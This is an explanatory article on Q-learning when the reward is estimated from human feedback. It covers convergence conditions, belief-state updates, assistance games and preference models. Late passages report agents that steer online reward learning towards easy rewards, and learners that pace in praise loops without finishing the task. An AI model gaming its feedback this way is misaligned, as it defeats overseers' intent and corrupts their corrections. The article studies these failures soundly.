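# Q-learning with an uncertain reward that is revised from human feedback

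## Q-learning and the reward it assumes

Q-learning is a method by which a computer program, called an agent, learns through trial and error which action to take in each situation. The agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and raises or lowers that estimate as rewards arrive. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 doctoral thesis. It became one of the standard algorithms of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties without being shown the right answer.

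The standard theory assumes a fixed reward that the agent can observe. For many tasks, nobody can write down such a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can still watch the agent and judge its behaviour, and software can estimate a reward from their judgements. The agent then maximises this estimate while people continue to correct it.

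### States, actions and Q-values

Q-learning works on a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the average immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities and averages depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

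Rewards that come later count for less. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as an interest rate, as the chance of living another step, or as a trick to keep an infinite sum finite. In one of their examples, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.2 changes which first move is best.

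The Q-value of an action in a state, Q⋆(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that had all the Q-values would need nothing else, since it could simply take the action with the highest one. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q⋆(s′, b)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions b available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

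### The update by hand

The agent starts out without T or R. All it has is experience: it was in s, took a, received a reward r and landed in s′. Q-learning uses each such experience to correct the current estimate, Q(s, a):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

The target is r + γ max Q(s′, b). The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards it. At α = 1 the target replaces the old estimate entirely, which is unwise if outcomes are partly random. When α is near 0, the agent barely learns.

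Take a household robot that starts each day in the hall. It can sweep the hall, which earns 5 and ends the day, or go to the kitchen, which earns nothing. In the kitchen it can only wash the dishes, which earns 10 and ends the day. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let every estimate start at 0.

- On day one the robot goes to the kitchen. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the estimate for going stays at 0.
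- It washes the dishes. The target is 10, and the estimate for washing rises from 0 to 5.
- On day two it goes to the kitchen again. The target is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for going rises to 2.25.

If the robot keeps trying every action, the estimates approach 10 for washing, 9 for going to the kitchen and 5 for sweeping, so going to the kitchen is the right choice.

On day two the robot earned nothing for walking to the kitchen, but its estimate for that action still rose because the target included the robot's own estimate of what would come next. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It spreads both information about a distant reward and errors in the estimates backwards, one step at a time.

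The example also shows why an agent has to explore. Suppose the robot had swept the hall on day one. Its estimate for sweeping would have risen to 2.5 while its estimate for the kitchen stayed at 0. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never have tried the kitchen. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate.

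These random moves do not distort the estimates, because the target uses the best next action whatever the agent does next. The agent therefore learns about the greedy policy while following a different one, which makes Q-learning an off-policy method. For the same reason, the agent can also learn from experience that an earlier policy produced.

### From a table to a network

The robot needs a table with only three entries, but a video game would need an entry for every combination of screen image and move. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), that takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs one Q-value for each legal move. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its output towards the same kind of target as before. But each adjustment changes the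 estimates for many states at once, and because the targets are calculated from the network's own estimates, they change too.

Part of their answer was a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that the agent samples at random to learn from. Their buffer held the last million frames of a ten-million-frame run, and each update used 32 experiences. Random sampling breaks up the correlation between neighbouring frames, which look much alike. The idea goes back to Lin in 1992, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) adds that replay lets the agent use a rare experience for more than one update. Kumaran and Hassabis report in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that DQN's performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off.

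### What the convergence proof needs

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true Q-values with probability 1. Their conditions are:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent keeps a separate table entry for each pair.
- Rewards stay within some bound, and the average reward for an action depends only on the state and the action. It is stationary, in other words: it does not drift over time.
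- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfies the condition on step sizes. Its sum is infinite, which lets the agent correct any bad starting estimate, and the sum of its squares is finite, so the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to average out.

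The proof uses an imaginary card game that shows exactly where the reward comes in. Each card records one experience's state, action, reward, next state and step size, and the cards are stacked in order. To play an action in some state, the player searches down from the top of the deck for a card that matches both, then tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads equals that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with the cards beneath it. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom collects the agent's initial estimate, and the game ends.

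Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current estimates are exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transitions approach those of the real world, so its optimal values approach the real Q-values. This works because the cards are an unbiased sample of the real rewards.

Q-learning can be slow even when it is guaranteed to converge. Kaelbling and colleagues call guarantees of eventual convergence "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", and they found that Q-learning needed 531,000 steps on a maze of 3,277 states. A person could not sensibly score every step, so most methods fit a reward estimate to a modest number of human judgements and use it to score the rest.

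### What human feedback breaks

Human feedback directly violates the condition on rewards. When people's judgements revise the reward estimate, the same action in the same state earns a different reward than before, so the reward is non-stationary. In terms of the card game, the older cards carry rewards from estimates that the designers have since dropped, and an average over the whole deck matches neither the old reward nor the new one.

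Suppose the household robot's estimates have settled at 10, 9 and 5, and its owner then decides that the dishwashing was only worth 4. Going to the kitchen is now worth 3.6, so the robot ought to sweep, but its table still holds 9 for the kitchen. With no random moves, it makes five more trips to the kitchen before that estimate drops below 5 if α = 0.5, and 264 if α = 0.01. So the shrinking step sizes that the theorem requires do no harm when the reward is fixed, but they make the agent slow to respond to a late correction.

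A replay buffer can make the lag worse. Watkins and Dayan noted that reusing remembered experience biases learning towards the rewards the agent happened to receive. In a buffer as large as DQN's, up to a million stored rewards could predate the latest correction.

The average reward can also depend on more than the state and action even if nobody changes their mind about the goal. A trainer may praise a clumsy first attempt and ignore the same attempt a week later, when the agent usually does better. Such policy-dependent feedback makes the reward a function of the agent's history.

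Christiano and colleagues gathered human judgements on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment, and a reward model, a network trained on those judgements, supplied the reward everywhere else. If the reward model stopped changing and the convergence theorem's other conditions held, Q-learning would converge to the right Q-values for the reward model. The theorem does not include the true reward, meaning the one people want maximised.

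Revising the reward interferes less with the remaining conditions. Designers can keep a learned reward within bounds by rescaling it, as Christiano and colleagues did. The agent can still try every action in every state, but it can't explore only at the start, because an action that looked poor under the old reward estimate may be the best one under the new estimate. Using a neural network violates the requirement that Q-values be stored in a table, with or without human feedback, and Watkins's thesis had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

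Despite the theorem, it is not entirely clear how much this matters in practice. Kaelbling and colleagues noted in 1996 that many of these algorithms work in slowly changing environments, but that very little theory explained why. Whether the estimates settle depends on how fast the reward changes and whether it ever stops changing.

### Where researchers use Q-values and where they do not

Christiano and colleagues avoided Q-learning because of this difficulty. They chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make actions that lead to more reward more likely, without using Q-values to choose actions. They made this choice because such methods had already coped with changing rewards elsewhere, not because of a comparison with Q-learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the choice carried over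 to fine-tuning language models.

Q-learning is less useful for language models because researchers often treat a model's whole response as one action with one reward. There is then no next state, so the update loses the term γ max Q(s′, b) and, with it, most of what makes Q-learning distinctive.

Value-based methods, which learn Q-values or something close to them, also work with human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues list five such studies from 2018 to 2023 in their survey. Some of the methods are actor-critics, in which a learned value function guides the training of a separate policy. The main attraction is the replay buffer, which can greatly reduce the amount of interaction an agent needs, an important benefit in robotics and other control tasks. Relabelling, which means recomputing the stored rewards with the newest reward estimate, helped these methods work. In the survey, which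 reaches only to 2024, policy gradients are the established approach for language models, and value-based learning is a working alternative in games and control.

### When part of the state is hidden

Q-learning also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent looking for a printer in an office where two different places both look like "hall" but require different moves. An agent that treats them as one state cannot behave optimally. Q-learning still works when this assumption is slightly violated, but in some simple environments its estimates oscillate forever.

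A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that may only hint at the state. The agent can keep a belief state, a list of the probabilities it gives to each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

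Here O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arriving in s′, the sum runs over the old states s, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works through an example with a corridor of four squares. The goal is square 3, and the other squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the agent stays in place. The agent initially assigns a probability of one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

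After the move, but before the agent looks around, its probabilities of being in squares 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. If the agent moves east again and still sees no goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736.

The belief state summarizes everything in the agent's past that bears on where it is, so the agent can treat the belief as the state and assign Q-values to actions in each belief. But even four squares allow infinitely many beliefs, so a table can no longer hold all the Q-values. Treating the belief as the state also makes asking a question an ordinary action, whose Q-value reflects both the time it takes and how it changes the belief.

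The hidden variable in the formula can be the reward that a person has in mind instead of a location, and each piece of feedback is then an observation. Assistance games start from this idea, with a human and an agent sharing one reward that only the human knows.

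## Stating what is uncertain about the reward

"Uncertain reward" can mean several things. The true reward may be fixed but unknown, and the agent acts on its current estimate. The agent may instead treat that fixed reward as a hidden part of the state and account for its uncertainty when it plans. Or the person's reward may change over time. Designers have to choose one of these meanings before they choose an algorithm, because the same update rule computes a different quantity in each case.

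A variant of the household robot example illustrates the differences. Sweeping the hall still earns 5 and ends the day, and γ is still 0.9. In the kitchen, the robot can now wash the dishes or wipe the counter, and either one ends the day. Wiping the counter earns 4 for certain. The owner values clean dishes at either 10 or 0, and the robot gives each value a probability of one half.

### Acting on the current estimate

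The simplest approach is to use the current reward estimate in the standard update. Q-learning then computes the Q-values for that estimate, with the advantage that the table stays the same size. But the update does not account for the uncertainty in the estimate or the feedback the agent has yet to receive.

If the agent has a whole posterior over rewards, it needs to boil this down to one estimate. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the right choice is the mean. They inferred a posterior from an expert's behaviour and asked which policy does best on average across it. Their proof starts from a fixed policy, whose value from a given starting state is a weighted sum of rewards:

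V = Σ w(x) R(x)

Here x runs over the states, and the weight w(x) is the expected discounted number of visits to x. The weights depend on the policy and the environment's dynamics, but not on the reward. Averaging V over the posterior therefore replaces each R(x) in the sum with its posterior mean. This holds for every policy, so the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest mean V.

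The robot's mean reward for washing is 5. Going to the kitchen and washing is worth 9 if the owner cares about the dishes and 0 otherwise, which averages 4.5. Using the mean directly gives the same value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Sweeping is the better choice because it is worth 5.

The most probable reward cannot replace the mean. If the dishes were worth 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, the most probable reward would be 0 and washing would look worthless. The mean is 8, which makes the trip worth 7.2. Ramachandran and Amir also preferred the mean, because posteriors in these problems typically have several peaks.

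### When feedback is still to come

The proof holds the policy fixed while averaging over rewards, which is valid for an agent that will learn nothing more. But an agent that expects more feedback will act differently depending on whether it learns that the dishes matter, so its behaviour depends on the reward.

Suppose the owner is in the kitchen and will settle the question about the reward as soon as the robot arrives. The robot will then either wash for a reward of 10 or wipe for a reward of 4, an average of 7, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is more than sweeping. But the trip is still worth only 4.5 when calculated from the mean reward, so a robot that follows the mean sweeps the hall and ends its day without learning the answer.

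Averaging the Q-values of the candidate rewards doesn't always give the right value either, because the right value depends on what the agent will find out and when. The trip is worth 9 under one candidate and 3.6 under the other (where the robot would wipe the counter), so the average is 6.3. That is correct here only because the owner speaks before the robot has to choose. If the owner said nothing, the trip would be worth 4.5.

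Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a simple case in which a person reveals the entire true reward at a random time and the agent learns nothing about it before then. Until then, the best policy trades off the mean reward against the agent's ability to do well afterward under any of the candidate rewards. They compare this to an Uber driver without a customer, who drives to a spot close to many likely customers.

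If the chance of hearing the news is the same p at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a modified reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × (mean reward of s) + p × (mean optimal value from s)

The MDP's discount factor is (1 − p)γ. The second mean is over the candidates and assumes the agent acts optimally for each one. Ordinary Q-learning can handle this MDP without tracking beliefs, but it needs the optimal values for every candidate first. As p approaches 0, the second term disappears and the mean reward is enough again.

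### Making the reward part of the state

Feedback usually arrives in pieces, and what the agent does affects which pieces it gets. To handle this, the agent can learn a Q-value for every combination of state, belief and action. Let θ label the candidate rewards and let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to each. The update becomes:

Q(s, b, a) ← Q(s, b, a) + α × ( r̄ + γ max Q(s′, b′, c) − Q(s, b, a) )

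Here r̄ = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) is the mean reward under the current belief, b′ is the belief after the next piece of feedback, and the maximum runs over the next actions c. The agent never sees the true reward, but it can calculate r̄, so r̄ still serves as the immediate reward. The next state now includes whatever the agent has just learned, which is how the trip to the kitchen gets its value of 6.3.

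This formulation also restores the condition of the convergence theorem that human feedback violated. A correction now changes the agent's belief, but r̄ stays the same for each combination of state, belief and action. The theorem applies again, provided that the number of beliefs is finite, the agent has an accurate model of how the person gives feedback, and the person's way of giving it doesn't change.

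Adding the agent's belief about the reward to the state makes the Q-table larger. A robot with 12 locations and three possible beliefs (it has heard nothing, it has heard that the dishes matter, or it has heard that they don't) has 36 states to learn about. Three beliefs are enough only if the owner's answer is always clear and final. Ambiguous feedback can leave the robot assigning a candidate reward any probability between 0 and 1. Rounding each probability to the nearest tenth gives 11 beliefs for two candidate rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, which makes 132, 792 and 12,012 states with 12 locations. With more than a handful of candidates, the method needs some approximation.

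### Assistance games

To update its belief, the agent needs to know how the person's behaviour depends on what the person wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) includes this dependence in a model called a hidden-goal MDP. A person picks a goal from a finite list, and an assistant sees the world and the person's actions but not the goal. This amounts to a set of ordinary MDPs with the same states, one for each goal, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in.

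The person follows a fixed rule π(h | s, θ), the probability of doing h in state s when the goal is θ. If the goal affects only the person's behaviour and the reward, the belief update for POMDPs reduces to:

b′(θ) = π(h | s, θ) b(θ) ÷ Σ π(h | s, θ′) b(θ′)

Suppose the owner reaches for the dish brush with probability 0.8 if the dishes matter and 0.2 if they don't. A robot that starts with a probability of 0.5 that the dishes matter raises it to 0.8 when it sees the owner reach for the brush.

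Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the assistant's actions optimally is PSPACE-complete, even if the outcome of every action is certain. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. However, their proof uses a contrived case in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and they expect realistic cases to be easier.

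In that model the person is part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player who also plans. Their game, now usually called an assistance game, consists of:

- a set of world states S, with a transition function that depends on both players' actions;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
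- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward R(s, h, a; θ) that both players receive;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor.

Only the human observes θ. Since both players receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without a separate bonus for either.

One of their examples concerns office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who ignores the robot will make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot will follow with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's turn. An algorithm that treats every demonstration as an attempt to maximise immediate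 reward would misinterpret this human's choice. The robot will get no more feedback after the human's turn, so it acts on the mean of θ, as Ramachandran and Amir's result prescribes.

Games in which two players hold different information are generally far harder to solve than POMDPs, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game reduces to a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a complete rule for the human, for instance "add bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". Because θ is the only private information, the coordinator can choose optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

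The reduction assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people. It also gives the coordinator an enormous number of options. If the human has |H| actions, there are |H|^|Θ| possible rules, and each can be paired with any of the robot's actions.

### A cheaper Bellman update

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids listing the rules. Its test problem is a kitchen in which a human and a robot prepare a dish together and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, each player has three options at every step: add one ingredient, add the other, or do nothing. The coordinator has 27 options if there are two recipes and 2,187 if there are six.

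The human knows θ, so a planner can work out the human's best action for each θ separately. Planning runs backwards from the end of the game. By the time the planner considers a step, it already has candidate plans for everything that follows. A plan σ consists of the robot's action a now and a follow-up plan σ(h) for each action h that the human might take. Its value is:

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max_h Σ T(s, h, a, s′) V_σ(h)(s′, θ)

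The sum runs over the next states s′. The maximum replaces the whole list of rules, so the planner only has to consider the robot's three actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut always preserves the optimal policy. At the start of the game, the robot picks the plan with the highest average value under its belief.

With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Two approximate methods were adapted to handle continuous beliefs in larger problems. One calculates values only at a representative set of beliefs, with an error that shrinks as the set becomes denser. The other samples possible futures in a search tree.

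The update also works when the human makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. A common assumption is that this likelihood rises exponentially with the action's Q-value.

In the solutions, the human acts to teach the robot which dish they want. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn, because any ingredient might mislead the robot. Pairs that played this way always made the right dish. Pairs failed up to half the time when the human acted as if alone and the robot interpreted the actions on that basis. These humans were simulated, and the robot's success depended heavily on how they behaved. In a separate test that varied the robot's assumptions, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time with a human who taught, about 70% with a rational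 human who didn't, and about 40% with an error-prone human who didn't. A small pilot study suggested that real people teach robots in this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

All of this is planning, with transition probabilities and a model of the human supplied in advance. A Q-learner would have to estimate the same values from experience, and it would still need the model of the human to update its belief.

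### Learning first or learning while acting

Reward learning often has two stages. People give feedback until the designers have a reward, and the agent then maximises it. Shah, Freire and colleagues argued for merging the stages in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), they showed that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026), they also showed that such an assistant could satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

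An agent that can learn while acting can also do all its learning first, so its best policy is at least as good as the best two-stage policy. It can do better by postponing a question until the answer matters and by choosing its early actions with later feedback in mind. For example, the household robot can walk to the kitchen before it knows what it will do there, while a two-stage robot would have to settle the value of the dishes before leaving the hall.

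The argument compares optimal policies, and the main difficulty is finding them. Laidlaw and colleagues write that earlier work on assistance games dealt with fewer than 20 possible goals, while the building game they developed their method for has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

The other major difficulty is modelling the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's belief update depends on the human's entire policy, so to interpret what a person did, the robot has to know what the same person would have done with other goals. People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated humans who were learning their own rewards by trial and error. A robot that modelled this learning improved results for most of these humans, but one that assumed they already knew what they wanted and only made random mistakes could lead to worse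 results than having no robot.

Merging the stages also lets the agent steer its own feedback. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, showed that some agents of this kind will push the learning process towards a reward that is easy to earn. In an assistance game, θ is fixed and the belief follows Bayes' rule, so the average of the robot's possible future beliefs equals its present belief, whatever it does. The robot therefore can't expect its actions to shift its belief towards an easier reward. But the calculation uses the robot's own model of the human, so the protection depends on how accurate that model is.

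### When the person's reward changes

So far we have assumed that θ stays the same. But the owner may care about the dishes in January and no longer care by June. If the robot has no influence over this, we can model θ as changing according to fixed probabilities, like any other hidden part of the state. The robot then has to give old feedback less weight, and it can never be completely sure of the current θ.

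Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person's preference change from round to round in a repeated assistance game, as long as the sequence is fixed before play begins. Their algorithms achieve a long-run average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They also prove that learning is fundamentally limited if preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

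That is the harder case, since the robot's own behaviour may change the owner's mind. Adding θ to the state again enlarges the table, but this time it doesn't determine which reward should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A single action can now have several rewards, one for each state of mind the person might be in. If the robot washes the dishes in June, the January owner would give it 10 and the June owner 0.

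In practice, the training set-up determines which preference counts. A Q-learner that receives feedback as it goes along scores each step by what the owner wants at that moment, regardless of whether the owner would have welcomed the change in preference. One that trains on a reward model from January and never updates it keeps scoring by the old preference, even if the owner has since changed their mind after careful thought. The two learners can apply the same update rule to the same experience and arrive at different Q-values, each correct for its own objective.

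## Turning human feedback into a reward estimate

Suppose the owner presses a thumbs-up button as the household robot walks to the kitchen. The press could mean that the step was worth something in itself, that walking to the kitchen was the right choice, or that the robot did better than it usually does. These are different quantities, and an estimator built for the wrong one can learn the wrong reward even from sincere feedback. Designers therefore have to decide what the signal measures before they fit a model to it.

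### Scores and right-or-wrong signals

Numerical scores are the simplest case. If people score single actions, software can look for the function Ĥ(s, a) that minimises the sum of squared errors:

Σ ( Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a) )²

Here H(s, a) is the score a person gave. If a table stores a separate estimate for each state and action, the loss is smallest when each estimate is the average of its scores, so dishwashing that earned scores of 10, 8 and 9 gets an estimate of 9. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives this loss as a standard one for TAMER, a method for training an agent with live human scores.

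Live scores arrive late because people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The robot in that paper chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took 6 to 24 more actions before a score came in. TAMER handles this delay by spreading each score over the recent actions, in proportion to how likely the person was to be reacting to each one.

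A person can also give one score for a whole episode after it ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies this case, with scores chosen from a small set of levels. Its algorithm's average shortfall per episode, compared with the best policy, provably shrinks as the number of episodes grows. Scoring whole episodes is less work for the person, but the software has to work out which steps led to the score.

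Right-or-wrong signals ask even less of people. The Advise algorithm counts them separately for each state and action. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and let C be the probability that the trainer labels an action correctly. The probability that the action is a good one is then

P = C^Δ ÷ ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give Δ = 2 and P = 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or 0.94. A trainer who guesses has C = 0.5, and P stays at 0.5 however many labels they give.

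P doesn't measure how much an action is worth, so it cannot replace r in the Q-learning update. Advise leaves the agent's reward unchanged. It multiplies the agent's existing probability of choosing the action by P, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this method because the feedback then affects behaviour immediately. An agent that must weigh a small mistake now against a large gain later still needs a reward from another source.

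### Comparisons of two clips

Many people who could not put a number on a robot's movements can still say which of two clips they prefer. The usual way to turn such answers into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the estimated rewards along the two clips. The model assumes that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) ÷ ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ) = 1 ÷ ( 1 + exp(R₂ − R₁) )

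Equal sums give 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward estimate to make the answers people gave more probable. The standard loss for one answer is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to that answer. If the rewards are stored in a table and the step size is η, one training step raises the estimate for each action in the preferred clip by η(1 − P) and lowers the estimate for each action in the other clip by the same amount.

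Suppose the robot currently estimates the reward for washing the dishes at 1 and for wiping the counter at 2, and that η = 0.5. The owner sees a clip of each and prefers the washing. The model gave that answer a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e), or 0.27, so each estimate moves by 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37. The estimate for washing rises to 1.37 and the one for wiping falls to 1.63. The model now gives the same answer a probability of 0.43, so the same answer again would move each estimate by only 0.28. Each change also makes the rewards in the replay buffer out of date, so it is important to relabel them.

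### The constant that comparisons leave open

The formula contains only the difference R₂ − R₁. Adding the same constant c to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount and leaves the predicted answer unchanged, so no number of such comparisons can determine c.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends, because every value rises by c ÷ (1 − γ). If episodes can end, the ranking can change because a policy that ends early collects c fewer times.

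The household robot from the first section, which chose between sweeping for a reward of 5 and going to wash the dishes for a reward of 10, shows how much this can matter. Suppose it can also stand in the hall forever for a reward of 0, with γ = 0.9.

| Constant added to each step | Sweep the hall | Go and wash the dishes | Stand still forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 | Wash |
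| −5 | 0 | −0.5 | −50 | Sweep |
| +2 | 7 | 12.8 | 20 | Stand still |

All three rows fit the owner's comparisons equally well. A negative constant makes the robot hurry to finish, and a positive one makes it avoid finishing.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) recommend treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever and earns 0, so that clips can run past the end. Adding a constant c to the reward for each real step then raises the total for a clip with one real step and two steps in the final state by c, but raises the total for a clip with three real steps by 3c, so the constant no longer cancels out. The other common remedy is to give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues suspect that this practice spread partly because the model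 performs poorly without it.

Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards, because large rewards with an erratic judge predict the same answers as small rewards with a consistent one. The scale matters less for choosing actions, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy, but it does matter for judging how certain the estimate is.

### Why praise makes a poor reward

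People use praise to show a learner what is correct, not as something for it to collect, so feeding the owner's praise straight into the update as r, without estimating the reward, can teach the wrong behavior. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a dog owner who wants Fido to walk along a path into the house and gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. Fido learns to go inside if he takes the biscuits as signs of what is correct, but if he only wants biscuits, he learns to walk back and forth on the path forever.

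The arithmetic is easy to check for a robot. Put it in a corridor with squares A and B and then the kitchen, where the episode ends. The owner gives 1 for each step towards the kitchen and 0 for a step back. From B, going into the kitchen is worth 1. Pacing between A and B is worth

0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ ÷ (1 − γ²)

which is 4.74 at γ = 0.9. A Q-learner will correctly conclude that it should never arrive. Pacing pays whenever γ is above 0.62. At γ = 0.9, the owner would have to take away at least 0.71 for each step back to make the kitchen the best choice.

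Ho and colleagues used such loops to test whether people who teach with rewards treat them as something for the learner to maximise or as signals. Someone designing rewards for a reward-maximising learner should avoid creating a loop, or remove it once the learner starts to exploit it, but someone using rewards as signals has no reason to do so. Participants judged single actions by virtual dogs, then taught a dog that improved over time, and finally taught algorithms that interpreted the feedback in one of these two ways. In all three sets of experiments, people showed a strong bias towards signalling.

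A learner built for such teachers treats feedback as evidence about the intended behaviour and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, much as the assistant in a hidden-goal MDP does. Because the learner doesn't add up praise as if it were reward, it gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised actions.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found the same loops from the engineering side and called them "positive circuits". Human trainers tend to give more positive rewards than negative ones, so in a task with a goal, a far-sighted agent often collects the most reward by avoiding the goal. Earlier projects mostly avoided the problem by making their agents short-sighted, apparently without noticing the pattern. Designers who write a reward by hand rarely set γ below 0.9, but projects that learned from human rewards in episodic tasks had used 0.75 and 0.9.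 One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% as much as an immediate one.

TAMER sets γ = 0. It chooses the action with the highest predicted score without adding up later scores, which assumes that the person has already taken the consequences into account. Its model of the scores therefore also serves as a table of Q-values. This fails if the person scores only what each step earns by itself. The household robot would then sweep, which earns 5, instead of walking to the kitchen, which earns 0.

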